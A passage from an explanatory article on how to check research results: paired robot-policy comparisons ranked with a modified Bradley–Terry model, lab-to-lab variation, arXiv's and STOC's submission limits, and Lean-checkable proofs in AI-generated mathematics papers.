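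2. The evaluator arranges some objects and writes an instruction, such as an order to put a cup on a plate.
3. The evaluator runs one model until it finishes or runs out of time, restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other.
4. The evaluator gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why.
5. The server combines the verdicts from all the laboratories into one ranking.

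Both models face the same table and the same light, so the laboratories don't need to match one another. The usual way to turn such verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor an ability θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

A lead of 1 in ability gives a 73 percent chance of winning. Atreya and colleagues changed the model because an impossible task reveals nothing about which competitor is better. In their version, the algorithm sorts comparisons into groups of tasks and works out how hard each group is from the verdicts alone:

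P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ)]

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), νₜ is the share of comparisons in group t, τₜ is the group's difficulty, and ψ allows a model to be unusually good or bad at that group. Each term is roughly the chance that A succeeds at the task and B fails. Suppose A has an ability of 1, B has 0, and neither is unusually good or bad at the group. On a task of difficulty 0, A succeeds where B fails 37 percent of the time. On a task of difficulty 5, this happens less than 2 percent of the time, because both nearly always fail.

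Atreya and colleagues had evaluators make 612 paired comparisons of seven models. After each comparison, the evaluators also ran the other five models on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The researchers used all the runs to produce a reference ranking. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per model. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

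The reference ranking favours the new method, though, because it uses the same tasks and rooms and includes the runs from the paired comparisons, while the conventional test used other tasks. The result therefore shows that a modest sample of comparisons can substitute for the full set, but it is weaker evidence that the conventional ranking was wrong.

The workload per laboratory is low. At three minutes a run, the whole exercise would take about 214 hours, or 31 hours for each of the seven institutions. Evaluators earn one credit for each comparison and can spend it on a comparison involving their own model, so a laboratory does about as much work as it would alone but gets results from many rooms. Several institutions also donated comparisons for researchers who have no robot.

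Model makers run their software on their own servers and send commands to the robots over the internet. This lets companies take part without handing over their models, but outsiders can't inspect what they are testing. Atreya and colleagues have not examined whether a dishonest evaluator could distort the ranking. The method also works poorly for narrow questions, such as whether a new camera angle helps, because many other things change between comparisons.

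### Variation that remains

Even robots of the same model differ in their hardware and calibration. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained its software on a large fleet and tested it on two robots that had not supplied training data. Each robot made 60 attempts at each of five tasks, one of which was folding clothes. Testing on new machines shows whether a skill transfers to another robot of the same type, and a laundry would need to know at least that before buying one.

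Test conditions also drift over time. *Mulligan* (2026) compares real-robot success rates only within a single round, because the surroundings can change from day to day. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*'s tests of low-cost arms, the velcro and a small carton wore out over the trials, and a front camera was misaligned for all but one of the control models. Each task ran at only one workstation, so nobody knows whether a second would have given the same scores. Pairing, as in RoboArena, removes much of this drift from a comparison but leaves each model's absolute success rate uncertain.

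*Operationalising reproducibility in soft robotics* proposes giving laboratories the same test kit to deal with differences between them. The article suggests starting with five to ten institutions, which would run calibration tests against a known baseline and upload their data with shared scripts. Other laboratories could make the kit from open designs. This is still only a proposal, and it covers the test equipment but not the robots.

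A cheaper option is to have collaborators test the software. The team behind *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), a method for teaching robots to pick things up, sent its trained models, set-up instructions and scoring method to the company Hello Robot, the research institute Ai2 and a group at UCLA. Their results broadly matched the team's own. The team chose these testers, who would probably have asked for help when something went wrong, but most robotics papers have no outside testers at all.

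### Limits on volume

All of these measures need people to do the checking, and the number of papers is growing faster than the number of checkers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained why arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026. The server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when it also received almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools and calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions in arXiv's computer science category for AI grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to 闻乐 (2026) on the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

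arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month of the cap, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. That is 4 percent more than in September. A total that doubles every two years grows by about 3 percent a month, so the cap had no visible effect on the trend. One month is too short to judge it, but there is an obvious loophole. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns.

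The cap could discourage authors from cutting one study into several thin papers, a habit arXiv complains about. It could also discourage reproductions. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, so a researcher who works alone and has two submissions a month will probably not use one to report that someone else's robot works as described.

For its 2027 meeting, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now allows each author at most five submissions, makes all submissions public under their authors' names, and requires authors to disclose substantial use of AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. It gives the example of ICLR, which received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier.

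STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a human author to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor. The recordings test whether the authors understand their paper, not whether it is right, so a paper with a correct proof could be rejected because the speaker was nervous.

STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without limits. STOC's submission list has 1,665. Nobody can tell how many there would have been under the old rules. The committee describes the new rules as experiments.

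### Results that come with a check

Mathematics can handle large numbers of papers without depending on reviewers' time, because computers can check proofs written as code. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an AI model, which reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. Within a day it withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). In November the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45 percent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

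Such code is usually in Lean, a language in which mathematicians state a theorem and write its proof as a program. A small, heavily tested part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before it and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Readers can run this check on their own computers, so they don't have to trust the author, whether human or AI. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem in the paper, but that is much quicker than reading a hundred-page proof.

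About 325 of OpenAI's papers came with an automatic check, while the other 400 or so still needed human readers to check them. The author does the work of providing the check once, and every later reader saves time. With an ordinary paper, each group that wants to check it has to start again.

A robot result can't be checked this way because the file would leave out most of what the claim depends on. A computer can confirm that 18 successes out of 20 is 90 percent, but not that the shirts were ordinary, that nobody was steering the robot or that it would do as well tomorrow. A proof also covers every case its theorem mentions, whereas 20 attempts cover only a sample of the shirts a robot might handle.

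Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, compare AI systems that operate computers with those that operate robots. Software usually reports whether an action worked, but a robot often has no such signal. Its actions may be impossible to undo and hard to simulate, and it can be difficult to tell afterwards whether the robot has achieved its goal. Of the 64 benchmarks they examined, only three explicitly tested whether a system can judge its own results.

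Machine learning experiments that run entirely in software fall between these two cases. Anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can rerun them, and AI agents may soon do so routinely. But neither a rerun nor a kernel can show whether the authors tuned the rival methods fairly.

The closest thing robotics has to an automatic checker is a simulator that predicts what a real robot would do. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes one trained on video. From the opening camera image and the commands that a control model had issued, it generated a video of what would happen next. A language model then judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. For six models from the RoboArena rankings, each tested over 90 sessions, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

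This is a striking result, but it rests on only six models, and one very good or very bad model can produce a high correlation by itself. The simulator also used commands from sessions that real robots had already carried out. To replace the robot, it would have to keep generating images for the control model to react to, and errors in those images could build up.

### Who pays for the checking

Stricter standards can favour rich laboratories. The fleet study compared five learned control models on five tasks, with 120 attempts per model on each task, or 3,000 attempts in total. At three minutes each, those attempts take 150 hours. A group with dozens of robots can do that in a few days, but a doctoral student with one robot arm would need about a month of full-time work. If reviewers began to expect that many attempts, some students would move to topics that don't need a robot.

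Credits, donated tests and code policies that exempt private data help with this. STOC's named submissions could do the opposite, since reviewers may give a paper the benefit of the doubt if they know it comes from a famous group. Anonymous review exists partly to protect little-known authors.

Whether rules slow down exploration is harder to test. NeurIPS submissions rose by nearly 40 percent in the year of the new programme, so the rules evidently did not deter many authors, although the field was growing quickly anyway. A checklist takes little time and probably has little effect on exploration. But having to run hundreds of extra robot trials before publishing could delay a new idea by months, and a group may try fewer ideas as a result.

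Checking only some papers would limit the delay. SIGMOD, a database conference, ran reproduction exercises as early as 2008, and its organisers recommended concentrating on accepted papers, which were likely to have more impact. The vast majority of the authors whose work they tested said the process had helped them.
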